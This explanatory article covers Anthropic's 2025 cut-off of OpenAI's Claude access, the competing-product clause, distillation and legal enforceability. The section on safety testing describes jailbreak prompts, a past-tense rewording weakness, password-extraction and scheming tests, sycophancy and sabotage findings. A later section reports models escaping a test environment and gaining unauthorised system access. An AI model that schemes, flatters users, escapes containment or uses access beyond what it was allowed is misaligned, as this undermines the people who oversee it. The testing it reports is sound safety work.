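# Anthropic's 2025 withdrawal of OpenAI's access to Claude

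## What happened, and what each company said

In late July 2025, the American AI company Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its Claude models. OpenAI, a rival, had been a paying customer and was about to release a new model, GPT-5. Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models is normal in the industry.

Both companies build large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and write prose and software. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI has a much larger public following. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, had nearly 700 million weekly users by August 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025). Anthropic was strongest that summer among programmers. The two companies do not get along, and relations had not improved by the following year,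 when Fortune (2026) reported that their chief executives had refused to hold hands for a group photograph at a summit.

Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, but each can be the other's customer because both sell their models to other businesses. Customers usually buy access through an API (application programming interface), a paid channel through which their software sends requests to a model and gets answers back. A program can send thousands of requests and store every answer without anyone typing into a chat window. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, a coding agent. A programmer describes a job in ordinary language, and Claude Code reads the existing files, writes or changes the code, and runs it. The accusations against OpenAI concern both the API and Claude Code, and much of the press did not distinguish between them.

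The magazine Wired broke the story on Friday 1 August 2025. Its unnamed sources said Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access that Tuesday, 29 July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025), nine days after the reported cut-off.

Coding was a sensitive subject at the time. On 25 July, The Information had reported an "extremely positive" early reaction to the unreleased GPT-5 from at least one person who had used it, under a headline about its coding. Claude Code had led that market until then, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The cut-off probably came too late to change GPT-5. Tom's Guide, in *Anthropic pulls OpenAI's access to Claude*, expected it to do little harm because OpenAI had likely finished its early comparisons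 by then.

### What OpenAI reportedly did with Claude

Wired's sources said that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API. PYMNTS reported that this let OpenAI compare Claude with its own models at coding and creative writing, and see how Claude responded to safety-related prompts. The Decoder listed the topics of those prompts as child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. Comparing several models' scores on the same tasks is called benchmarking, and testing how a model responds to harmful requests or behaves in risky situations is called safety evaluation.

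The sources did not describe OpenAI's tests in any detail, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is a public guide to the general method.

A developer first writes a task, which is an input and a rule for what counts as success. One of Anthropic's examples involves a login system that lets people in when they leave the password blank. To compare two models on this task, the developer's testing program (the "harness") sends the faulty code and an instruction to fix it to both Claude, through the API, and the in-house model. The harness then checks whether each repaired program rejects an empty password and whether everything that worked before still works, so no person has to judge the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used public benchmark, consists of 500 problems of roughly this kind from real software projects.

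The harness runs each task several times, because a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. In Anthropic's example, a model that succeeds on 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The harness then adds up the results and produces a score for each model. A developer would want the API for this because a program can easily run a few hundred tasks several times each, which would be tedious in a chat window.

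Creative writing can't be checked mechanically in this way, so the developer asks people, or another model working from written criteria, to grade each answer or pick the better of two. OpenAI used side-by-side comparisons for web design and reported in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) that its testers preferred GPT-5's work to that of an earlier model, o3, 70% of the time.

For the safety prompts, the grader checks whether the model refused, complied, or gave a partial and harmless answer. A good set of prompts also includes innocent requests that resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get full marks.

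A developer whose in-house model solves 70% of a set of coding tasks can't tell much from that score without another model's score on the same tasks. Suppose Claude solves 80%. The developer now knows there is a gap and can look for its source in the tasks that only Claude solved. Perhaps the in-house model handles short programs well but fails on large ones. Engineers can then work on that weakness. Benchmarking can therefore help a company improve its own model even if none of Claude's output is used to train it.

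Outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI learned in this way. The detailed benchmark tables OpenAI published for developers alongside GPT-5 compare it only with other OpenAI models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines distillation as "training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one". The developer collects the stronger model's answers and trains the new model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But distilling a competitor's model can transfer abilities that the competitor spent a great deal of time and money developing.

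Nothing in the reported tests requires distillation. But a developer who runs a large comparison ends up with a file of Claude's answers, and Anthropic can't directly see what happens to that file. Anthropic says it recognises distillation mainly from patterns in the requests it receives, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, spread over many coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow ability.

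### The statements

Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty told Wired that Claude Code had become "the go-to choice for coders everywhere", so it was no surprise that "OpenAI's own technical staff were also using our coding tools" before GPT-5 came out. "Unfortunately, this is a direct violation of our terms of service," Nulty said. The competing-product clause in those terms forbids customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. Nulty also said that OpenAI would keep API access for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

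Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, replied that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". She said OpenAI respected Anthropic's decision but found it "disappointing considering our API remains available to them".

Nulty complained about OpenAI's use of Claude Code, which programmers ordinarily use to write software. Wong defended the evaluation of rival models, and her remarks quoted in the press did not mention Claude Code. Even if she was right about benchmarking, that would not answer Anthropic's complaint. Neither spokesperson said what OpenAI's staff had been writing with Claude Code. This matters because they might have been writing software for training GPT-5, or only an internal web page.

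Employees of the two companies were blunter on the social network X, in an exchange that Kellogg reproduced in a Bluesky thread, *GpT5 iS sUcH a GrEaT cOdInG mOdEl*. Aidan McLaughlin, whom OpenAI lists among GPT-5's contributors, wrote a parody of an Anthropic announcement. In the parody, Anthropic wanted to ensure that the singularity (the hypothetical point at which AI begins to outrun human understanding) would be "helpful, harmless, and honest", so it had decided to "deny others working on the singularity the ability to chat" with its helpful, harmless and honest model. Anthropic itself uses those three adjectives to describe how an AI system should behave.

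Sam McAllister of Anthropic replied about fourteen hours later, calling the post "sad to see" and suggesting that McLaughlin might not have the full context. McAllister wrote that Anthropic had cut OpenAI off "for violating our API terms and for the heavy usage of Claude Code" among OpenAI's technical staff. McAllister attached the competing-product clause and an extract from OpenAI's website about using output to develop models, and repeated that access for safety evaluation and benchmarking would continue.

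McAllister gave two grounds, a breach of the API terms and the use of Claude Code, while Nulty had mentioned only the coding tools. McAllister also described the use as "heavy", which Nulty had not. If any use of Claude Code by OpenAI's engineers broke the terms, the amount should not matter. McAllister may have meant that Anthropic tolerated some use until it grew, or that Anthropic objected to the volume itself. But "heavy" is one adjective in a social media post, too little evidence to support a firm conclusion.

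### Who stands behind which claim

Both companies accept that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access, and Wong acknowledged this for OpenAI. OpenAI also accepts, in effect, that it had been evaluating Claude, because Wong defended the practice rather than denying it, though she did not describe what OpenAI had done.

Only Anthropic has alleged that OpenAI breached the contract and that OpenAI's technical staff used Claude Code. Nulty and McAllister both asserted that use on the record, which gives the claim some weight, but both work for Anthropic, and only McAllister called the use heavy. Neither said how many OpenAI staff had used the tool, for how long or for what.

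The date of 29 July, the connection to OpenAI's internal tools, and the list of subjects that OpenAI tested all come from Wired's unnamed sources. These details are probably right, because they fit Wong's reference to benchmarking and safety, and neither spokesperson disputed them in the published statements. But they are second-hand, and they concern the API tests, so they do not help establish what OpenAI's engineers did with Claude Code.

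### How "used our coding tools" became "trained GPT-5"

Neither Nulty nor McAllister said that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on Claude's answers, but some coverage gave that impression. Windows Report ran the headline *Microsoft rival Anthropic accuses OpenAI of misusing Claude to train GPT-5*, though the article's quotations from Nulty don't mention training. The Deep View, a newsletter, said that Anthropic had caught OpenAI "using Claude to build GPT-5" and that engineers had used Claude Code to "benchmark and improve" the new model. The second claim combines Nulty's complaint, which mentioned Claude Code, with the unnamed sources' account of what OpenAI did through the API.

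Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, was more careful about training, using the subheading "Testing, not training". But Crouse also wrote that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code "to test GPT-5", a link Nulty had not made. Crouse erred in OpenAI's favour too, reporting that OpenAI said it used the API to benchmark progress and "not to work on its own code". The second claim goes beyond Wong's quoted statement.

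Some coverage also got dates wrong. Crouse gave 1 August as the day Anthropic announced the move, but that was the day Wired published its report. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic cuts OpenAI’s Claude API access over alleged terms-of-service breach* said people told Wired about the decision "on Tuesday", apparently confusing the day of the cut-off with the day of the story.

Nulty alleged a breach of the terms but did not say that training was the breach. Readers can easily infer that OpenAI used Claude to train GPT-5, for two reasons. Nulty said that OpenAI's staff were using the tools "ahead of the launch of GPT-5", and a hurried reader can mistake that description of timing for one of purpose. Most reports also quoted the competing-product clause close by, which forbids, among other things, training competing models.

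Anthropic's later conduct gives some reason to doubt that it meant to accuse OpenAI of training on Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic explicitly accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts and identified which of Claude's abilities each company had targeted. Neither Nulty nor McAllister made any comparable charge against OpenAI in 2025. The comparison is not conclusive, since a short press statement differs from a long technical report, and Anthropic may have had suspicions that it could not prove or did not want to make public. But the headlines reported that Anthropic had accused OpenAI of training on Claude, or had caught it doing so, and the quoted statements support neither version.

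## The contract clause and how it applies to the reported uses

The clause that McAllister attached is section D.4 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard agreement for businesses that buy access to Claude. It says customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service". It gives two examples, "to train competing AI models" and to "resell the Services", and then adds "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". Customers also may not "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" (reverse engineering means probing a product to find out how it works), or help anyone else do any of this.

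The agreement does not define "build" or "competing", so their meaning is open to dispute. Two of its general rules help Anthropic. The first is that the word "including" is not limiting, so training and reselling are only examples of what the clause forbids. The second is that neither side counts as the drafter. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it, and this rule makes it harder for OpenAI to argue for such a reading.

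Anthropic does not appear to have changed the clause since the cut-off. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page on a site that tracks companies' terms, dates this version to 17 June 2025, six weeks before OpenAI lost access. A copy captured in October 2026 still had that date. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) had almost the same sentence without the ban on reselling, and the wording that Crouse quoted in August 2025 matches this older version. The difference hardly matters here, because nobody accused OpenAI of reselling Claude, but the older text clears up one ambiguity. In the current sentence, the words about approval follow "resell the Services", so a reader might think they apply only to reselling. In 2024 they came directly after the ban on training, so Anthropic could already approve exceptions to that ban.

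D.4 may not have covered everything OpenAI's staff did. Anthropic has separate terms for consumer accounts, which might have applied to an engineer who ran Claude Code from a personal account. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reproduces the consumer terms of May 2024. Those terms banned developing products that "supplant or compete with" Anthropic's, so the result would probably have been much the same.

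### Four uses of Claude

Training GPT-5 on Claude's answers would have broken the contract under any interpretation, even though customers own the answers they pay for. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* explains that customers may use Claude's answers to train a tool that sorts reviews into positive and negative, or one that summarises documents, but not to train a general-purpose chatbot, which is what ChatGPT is. However, neither Nulty nor McAllister alleged that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on Claude's answers.

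Using Claude Code to write GPT-5's software is a little less clear a case. If an OpenAI engineer asks Claude Code to speed up the program that feeds text to GPT-5 during training, Claude's answers never enter the training data, but the engineer has used Claude to make part of the software that produces a competing product. The ordinary meaning of "build" covers that work. The case for a violation gets weaker as the work moves away from the model. A page for booking meeting rooms, for example, is not part of GPT-5, and D.4 does not forbid competitors from being customers.

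Anthropic publicly alleged only that OpenAI's technical staff used Claude Code, not that they used it to write GPT-5's software. It is reasonable to guess that they did, since OpenAI's main products are AI models, but the alleged breach depends on that guess being right.

The clause does not mention benchmarking, though at least one other supplier's terms do. Among the rules Henderson and Lemley collected, those for Cohere's Aya Expanse model listed "benchmark" beside "train" and "improve" among the commercial purposes for which users could not generate data. Microsoft's terms forbade customers from using its AI services to "create, train or improve (directly or indirectly) any other AI service". Anthropic's clause includes "build" and "train" but not "improve". A developer that runs 500 coding tasks through Claude and its own model and records the two scores has not yet built anything. OpenAI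 reportedly made such comparisons, and Anthropic said they could continue.

The hardest case is a developer that compares answers to safety prompts and then adjusts its own model. Suppose Claude responds to a message about self-harm with sympathy and a helpline number, while the in-house model refuses curtly. The developer prefers Claude's approach, so its staff write new examples in a similar spirit and train the in-house model on those. Putting Claude's answers into the training data would have broken the ban on training. Because the staff only read the answers and learned from them, whether the developer broke the contract depends on how broadly "build" is interpreted.

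Wired's sources reported the safety comparisons. Wong's remark that companies test rivals' models to "improve safety" suggests that OpenAI acted on the results, but neither company's spokesperson described an adjustment.

### How far "build" can stretch

Anthropic can argue that testing is part of building, since comparing a model with Claude shows developers which weaknesses to fix. On this view, a company that sends requests to Claude for this purpose is accessing it "to build a competing product", even if it never trains on the answers. Whether a benchmark is allowed would then depend on the customer's purpose, so a bank could run one to choose a supplier, but OpenAI could not run the same one to improve GPT-5.

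OpenAI can reply that measuring a competitor's product is not building with it. A carmaker that times a rival's car around a track has not used that car to build its own, even if the lap times lead its engineers to rework the suspension. The broad reading also has no obvious limit. If anything that helps improve a rival model counts as building it, an OpenAI researcher who asks Claude to explain a statistics paper has broken the contract. It is hard to believe that a clause about building products was meant to reach that far, especially since Microsoft used the words "improve" and "indirectly" where it wanted them.

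OpenAI has the better argument about benchmarking. Anthropic has the better one about Claude Code, provided the engineers were working on GPT-5 or another competing product. Anthropic's willingness to let benchmarking continue doesn't necessarily concede OpenAI's argument, because the clause allows for uses "expressly approved by Anthropic" and the company can say it was granting an exception to a ban.

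### OpenAI's own ban

OpenAI restricts its customers similarly. A version of its *Services Agreement* that predates the dispute bars them from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, "except for a Permitted Exception". Its *Business Terms* (2023) had a comparable ban and spelled out an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, much like the tools Anthropic allows.

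Anthropic bans using its service to build any competing product, while OpenAI bans only using its models' output to develop competing models. A firm that used ChatGPT's answers to create a rival writing app, without developing its own model, would not break this OpenAI rule. But for a company that makes models, the two bans have nearly the same effect. If Anthropic's engineers used code written by an OpenAI model to train the next Claude, they would be using output to develop a competing model.

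"Develop" in OpenAI's terms can be read about as broadly as "build" in Anthropic's. If Anthropic's clause forbids benchmarking that helps a rival improve its model, OpenAI's arguably does too. OpenAI can't consistently defend benchmarking as an industry standard unless it reads its own rule narrowly.

Wong complained that OpenAI's API remained available to Anthropic, which Anthropic did not dispute. But OpenAI banned customers from using the output to develop competing models. This weakens the complaint, because an open API did not mean that OpenAI permitted what Anthropic accused it of doing. The complaint would be a good one if Anthropic's engineers had been writing Claude's training software with OpenAI's tools and OpenAI had knowingly let them, but Wong did not claim that. Anthropic also said it would keep access open for benchmarking, so if it kept its word, each company could still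 test the other's models.

### Why Anthropic did not need a court

Anthropic can suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer is breaking D.4, without first proving a breach. It must make only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice, and must restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, if it can be fixed. The agreement also excludes liability for the customer's losses during the suspension. To end the contract altogether, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice, whether it cites a serious breach or no longer wants the customer, unless the law prohibits it from providing the service.

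Neither company said which power Anthropic used, or whether OpenAI had negotiated different terms. If the standard terms applied and the cut-off came with less than a month's notice, it was probably a suspension.

A customer that objects must first try to settle the dispute informally. After 45 days, either side can take it to a private arbitrator, in San Francisco for American customers. The waiting period alone would have lasted until well after GPT-5's release. Either side can seek an injunction without going through this procedure, but OpenAI would then have had to persuade a judge that it urgently needed a competitor's product.

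*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 AI tools and found arbitration clauses in 51% of them, compared with 66% in an earlier study of online terms generally. Its main concern is ordinary users who never read the terms and could not afford a dispute. OpenAI can afford lawyers, but that doesn't help much when the supplier can act first and the dispute takes months.

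### Whether a court would enforce the clause

Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, doubt that American courts would enforce many AI companies' terms. They think courts are least likely to uphold bans on competition. By December 2024, when they wrote, AI companies had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for money or a court order over a breach of such terms. They also predicted that companies would enforce their bans on competition long before their bans on harmful uses.

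The argument starts with copyright. A software company can usually attach conditions to its program because it owns the copyright, and a user who ignores the conditions is copying without permission. Under current American law, text that a machine produces without a human author probably has no copyright. Anthropic also assigns whatever rights it has in Claude's answers to the customer. Anthropic would therefore have to rely on the contract alone.

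Federal copyright law can override a contract that would create something like copyright where Congress provided none. Lawyers call this preemption, and American courts disagree about how far it goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, because it binds only those who agreed to it. Another took a different view in 2022, when it rejected a claim against Google by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, but it sued Google for breaking its terms, which forbade copying the transcriptions. Henderson and Lemley think an AI company that sues over distillation is in almost exactly the same position, since it too would be trying to control the copying of text it does not own.

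A third case might help Anthropic. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, and in 2024 a federal judge there rejected a similar claim by the social network X against a company that had collected X users' public posts. But the judge distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract negotiated "between two sophisticated parties". OpenAI is sophisticated, but it is unclear whether it negotiated its terms with Anthropic. If its staff just clicked to accept the standard terms, the distinction may not save Anthropic's claim.

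All of this applies mainly to training, because a ban on training with Claude's answers restricts what a customer does with text, which is close to what copyright does. A ban on using Claude Code to write a rival's software looks less like copyright because it restricts the use of a service. So D.4 may be hardest to enforce in court against training, the use it forbids most clearly.

Competition law raises a separate problem. American companies are generally free to choose their customers, and a court will rarely force one to supply a rival. To do so, it would have to find something like an essential facility, a resource that competitors cannot reasonably duplicate. OpenAI would struggle to show that Claude was one, because it had strong models of its own. Selling to a rival on condition that it does not compete is legally riskier than refusing to sell. Henderson and Lemley point to a 2024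 case in which a court let plaintiffs proceed with a claim that LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that agreed not to compete with it.

Anthropic therefore took less legal risk by cutting off OpenAI than it would have by suing to enforce D.4. The cut-off may also have strengthened its position in any later dispute. Under a 2021 Supreme Court decision, a customer with lawful access does not commit computer hacking merely by breaking the terms of use. Getting around a block after the supplier has closed the account is more serious, and courts have much more experience with such claims.

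Distillation remains a legal gray area in 2026. The leading AI companies all treat it as a breach of their terms, according to *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), while critics warn that too much regulation could stifle competition. The paper uses an economic model to show that, if a company can reliably detect distillation, a large enough penalty will deter it completely. Anthropic's standard contract provides no such penalty. It excludes lost profits and, as far as the law allows, limits the damages either side can owe to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. That is a weak deterrent for a company that can spend billions of dollars on a new model, and losing access to Claude may well hurt it more.

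## Safety testing between rivals after the cut-off

When Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access, it promised to keep the API open to OpenAI for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Neither Nulty nor McAllister explained how Anthropic would separate these permitted uses from the rest. The difference would be hard to tell from the requests alone, because a request to repair a faulty program looks the same whether the engineer wants a benchmark score or a patch for GPT-5's training software. Safety tests can also look like ordinary engineering. In one such test, OpenAI gives the model an impossible programming task and checks whether it falsely claims to have finished.

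Anthropic could instead approve particular accounts or a particular team. The two companies had done something similar earlier that summer, when they agreed to test each other's models. They published the results on 27 August 2025, 29 days after the reported cut-off.

### The joint evaluation

Each company ran its own internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Neither company's tests included GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

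*Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI ran every test of Claude over a public API, and that both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that sit outside the model. A filter that screens incoming messages, for example, might block a harmful request before it reached the model, and the testers would learn nothing about the model itself. The model's training to refuse such requests stayed in place, since that was part of what the companies wanted to measure.

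Some of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model puts a developer's instructions above a user's. The testers hid a password in the developer's instructions and then tried to talk the model into revealing it. When one prompt asked Opus 4 for an acrostic that would reveal the password, Opus 4 offered an acrostic on the word "mushroom" instead. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on this test. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 in longer conversations where a user pushes the model to break the developer's rules. But OpenAI had originally written those conversations to defeat its own models, which probably gave Claude an advantage.

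The next set of tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, making roughly 1,200 prompts. The Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord wanted help concealing a prejudice against babies, old people and people with disabilities. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants and a summary of the landlord's legal duties, but the grader marked this as a failure.

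Claude had one clear weakness, which was harmful requests reworded as questions about history. Both Claude models answered a prompt asking for the most effective tactics for promoting racism "in the past". OpenAI's o3 resisted that prompt and was generally less vulnerable to this kind of rewording.

OpenAI also tested for hallucination, the tendency of models to make up facts, by asking questions the models had to answer without searching the web. The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of those about music and got only a quarter of the rest right. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often. In a test about real people, it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more facts. Refusing more often reduced the Claude models' mistakes, but on a separate set of short factual questions, the answers they did give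 were only about as likely to be right as o3's.

The most elaborate tests were for scheming, where a model acts against its instructions and hides it. OpenAI built 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one, a supervisor gives the model a restricted tool after it promises not to use it, but breaking the promise turns out to be the best way to do the job. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model, calculated how often the model schemed in each, and averaged the 13 rates.

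An average like this can mislead because a model that schemes every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 gets the same score, about 8%, as a model that schemes in about 8% of runs in every scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed, or did so in fewer than 5% or 50% of runs. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall, and o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Some models identified the scenario as a test, which makes a low rate less reassuring.

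Anthropic focused on how models behave under pressure or with malicious users. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model from either company appeared seriously misaligned (pursuing aims badly at odds with its developer's). OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and their answers included detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious, but often sycophantic (too eager to agree with the user), and they sometimes confirmed a user's delusions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* added that Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage.

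Both companies published unflattering results about their own products, which makes the exercise more credible. OpenAI conceded that Anthropic had found areas with "room for improvement" and said that GPT-5 had already improved on several of them. The exercise can't confirm that claim, because Anthropic had not tested GPT-5.

### Which access Anthropic withdrew

Press accounts differ on whether the cut-off ended the access OpenAI had used for these tests. Techzine reported that it did. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study*, drew on a TechCrunch interview with people from both companies and reported that the revoked access belonged to a separate OpenAI team. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the joint study and the cut-off were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep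 their access to Claude and said Anthropic hoped to make such collaboration "something that happens more regularly".

Gülen's version is more likely. It fits Anthropic's promise and Zaremba's remark that the cut-off was unrelated, which would be an odd thing to say if the cut-off had ended the study's own access. But it is second-hand and contains at least one apparent mistake. Gülen wrote that the joint research did not directly study sycophancy, but Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic listed sycophancy among the things it had tested for.

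If Anthropic did cut off one team and spare another, it could have done so by approving the safety team's accounts and closing the rest, without having to guess the purpose of each request. This would control who uses Claude, but not what OpenAI does with the findings. OpenAI's safety researchers can tell their colleagues what they learned, and in this case they published it. Any developer can now read that Claude refused too many factual questions and was vulnerable to harmful requests phrased in the past tense. Those findings are useful for building a competing model, and Anthropic had agreed to the tests that produced them.

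The testing for the joint evaluation took place before the cut-off, so it does not show that Anthropic kept its promise. Publication in late August shows only that the two companies were still willing to finish a project together. Carlini's remark is better evidence of goodwill at Anthropic, but it expresses one researcher's hope and does not confirm that OpenAI had access. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether OpenAI used the promised access after the cut-off, or on what conditions.

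### Does a cut-off discourage scrutiny?

A rival is in some ways an ideal tester, because it has expert staff, plenty of money and a commercial reason to find faults that the developer missed or preferred not to look for. OpenAI said the exchange had exposed its models to unfamiliar scenarios, including some about whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". But a company that can lose access because its engineers used a coding tool may hesitate to publish harsh criticism of the supplier, even if the supplier would never retaliate. The supplier also decides what counts as a safety evaluation. OpenAI had reportedly been sending Claude its own safety prompts before the cut-off, and Anthropic did not say whether it would have counted those.

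Anthropic can reply that a separate, approved channel protects this work. The joint evaluation supports that reply in one respect, because permission gave the testers better access than an ordinary customer has. A tester without permission who sends hundreds of disguised requests for forbidden information looks like a criminal, and the supplier's filters may block the requests or its staff may close the account. The companies could avoid this misunderstanding and relax the filters by agreeing in advance. Approval also settles the contractual doubt about benchmarking, since Anthropic's terms allow competing uses that it has "expressly approved".

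But the company that approves the testing can also withdraw its approval. Anthropic made its promise in a statement to the press, and neither company has published an agreement that would bind Anthropic to it. Testing can work well under this arrangement while the two companies get along, but the arrangement gives little protection to the test a supplier would most like to prevent.

Nobody has publicly identified a safety test that OpenAI abandoned because of the cut-off, so the harm remains possible but unproven. Researchers can also test rivals' models without a joint exercise. In 2025, participants in a research programme run by Anthropic tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between competing principles. Work on that scale depends on rivals leaving their APIs open, which gives some force to Wong's complaint that OpenAI's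 API remained available to Anthropic. Whatever OpenAI's engineers did with Claude Code, researchers connected with Anthropic could study OpenAI's models in bulk, while OpenAI had to rely on an exception to the cut-off to study Claude.

### The agreement that fell through in 2026

The companies do not appear to have published a second joint evaluation in 2026, but they came close to arranging one. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for weaknesses and dangers. Each would get API access to the other's commercially available models, but not unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

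These terms would have fixed some defects in the 2025 promise. A binding contract is harder to withdraw than a statement to the press. The data rule also addresses a reasonable fear about distillation, because a tester who deletes Claude's answers cannot later train a model on them. Engineers would still remember what they had learned, but no workable rule could prevent that.

Leaving out unreleased models was a more serious limitation, because by the time a rival finds a dangerous flaw in a released model, customers are already using it. The 2025 exercise did not cover GPT-5 because it had not yet been released, and the proposed terms would have excluded its successors too, at least until their release.

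Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a podcast's account that the companies reached the contract stage before abandoning the deal "for unknown reasons". This account is thin evidence for how the talks ended, though it fits The Information's headline. Ehsan suggested several obstacles, including trade secrets and distillation, but neither explains very convincingly why a deal limited to released models would fail. Any paying customer can already question those models and store the answers, so a tester would gain little beyond the extra answers the relaxed filters allowed.

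Legal liability is a better candidate. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, said that a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. Musk may have meant this as a point in the scheme's favour, because a company would have to take the warning seriously. But a company's lawyers might advise it not to invite the warning. Ehsan pointed out that a law requiring every developer to accept such tests would remove the advantage of staying out. Ehsan also saw a danger that the two largest companies, by certifying each other, could keep smaller competitors out without making anyone much safer.

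Interest in joint work revived after a summer of security incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to systems during testing, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection. In mid-September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported. His statement is not evidence that the companies had resumed testing each other's models.

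*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies were meanwhile giving more work to outside evaluators. An evaluator that does not sell models has no competing product to build, so the clause Anthropic used against OpenAI should rarely restrict it. It still needs the developer's permission for anything beyond ordinary access, and Huo reported doubts about how independent such evaluators are. *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA* (Antonelli, 2026) reports that in October evaluators themselves warned that their independence was at risk, as the two companies discussed how much control to have over the resulting safety reports.

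## Other cut-offs, before and since

About eight weeks before it cut off OpenAI, Anthropic withdrew most of its models from Windsurf, a start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy for $3 billion. Anthropic has since restricted Claude for another competitor, xAI, and for anyone using its Fable 5 model to develop advanced AI. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was cutting off a code editor that Elon Musk's SpaceX had just bought.

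### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf made a code editor with AI built in. Programmers picked a model, and Windsurf bought the answers from that model's developer. Windsurf was therefore Anthropic's customer and supplied Claude to its own users, but it also competed with Claude Code.

Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting almost all of its direct supply of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other providers, but not enough to meet demand. Windsurf stopped offering the two models to people on free plans and trials unless they brought their own API key, the code that identifies a paying customer. It also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

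At the launch of Claude 4 in May, Anthropic had already left Windsurf without the direct access it gave to three competing coding tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had been willing to pay for all the capacity it needed.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, confirmed that the reported takeover was the main reason for cutting off Windsurf, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to focus on customers who would stay. The shortage was probably real, but it explains only why Anthropic had to turn somebody away, not why it chose Windsurf when it had enough capacity for Cursor and Copilot. Windsurf users with personal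 keys also still used Anthropic's capacity, so the cut-off saved capacity only if the extra cost and bother put people off.

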